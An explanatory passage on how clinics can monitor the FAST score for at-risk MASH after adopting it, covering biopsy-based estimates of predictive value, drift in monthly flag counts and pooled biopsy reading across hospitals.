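Clinics can answer some questions without extra biopsies. If a clinic already takes a biopsy from every patient who scores 0.67 or more, it can estimate the test's predictive value by counting how many of them have at-risk MASH. With 100 such patients and a true value of 60%, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. The clinic would learn nothing about the patients the test missed, because patients with lower scores would not have had a biopsy. Hospitals can also record a new tool's results for a few months without showing them to doctors, to find out how often it fails and how many patients it would flag.

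After a clinic adopts the FAST score, it can watch for changes in the results without knowing who has the disease. If it tests 200 patients a month and about 40 usually score 0.67 or more, chance alone will rarely raise that number to 60. Such a jump could come from a new laboratory method for AST, a software update on the scanner or a change in which patients family doctors refer. The clinic would have to investigate, because a faulty test and sicker patients can both raise the count. A stable count is only partly reassuring, since the test could flag the usual number of people but the wrong ones.

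Small hospitals will rarely have enough biopsies to do this alone. They could pool their results, and the tool's maker could pay for part of the work, since European law already requires makers to monitor their products after sale. The pooled biopsies would also need some central reading. Otherwise, a hospital with a strict pathologist might adjust its cut-off to correct a problem that the test does not have.
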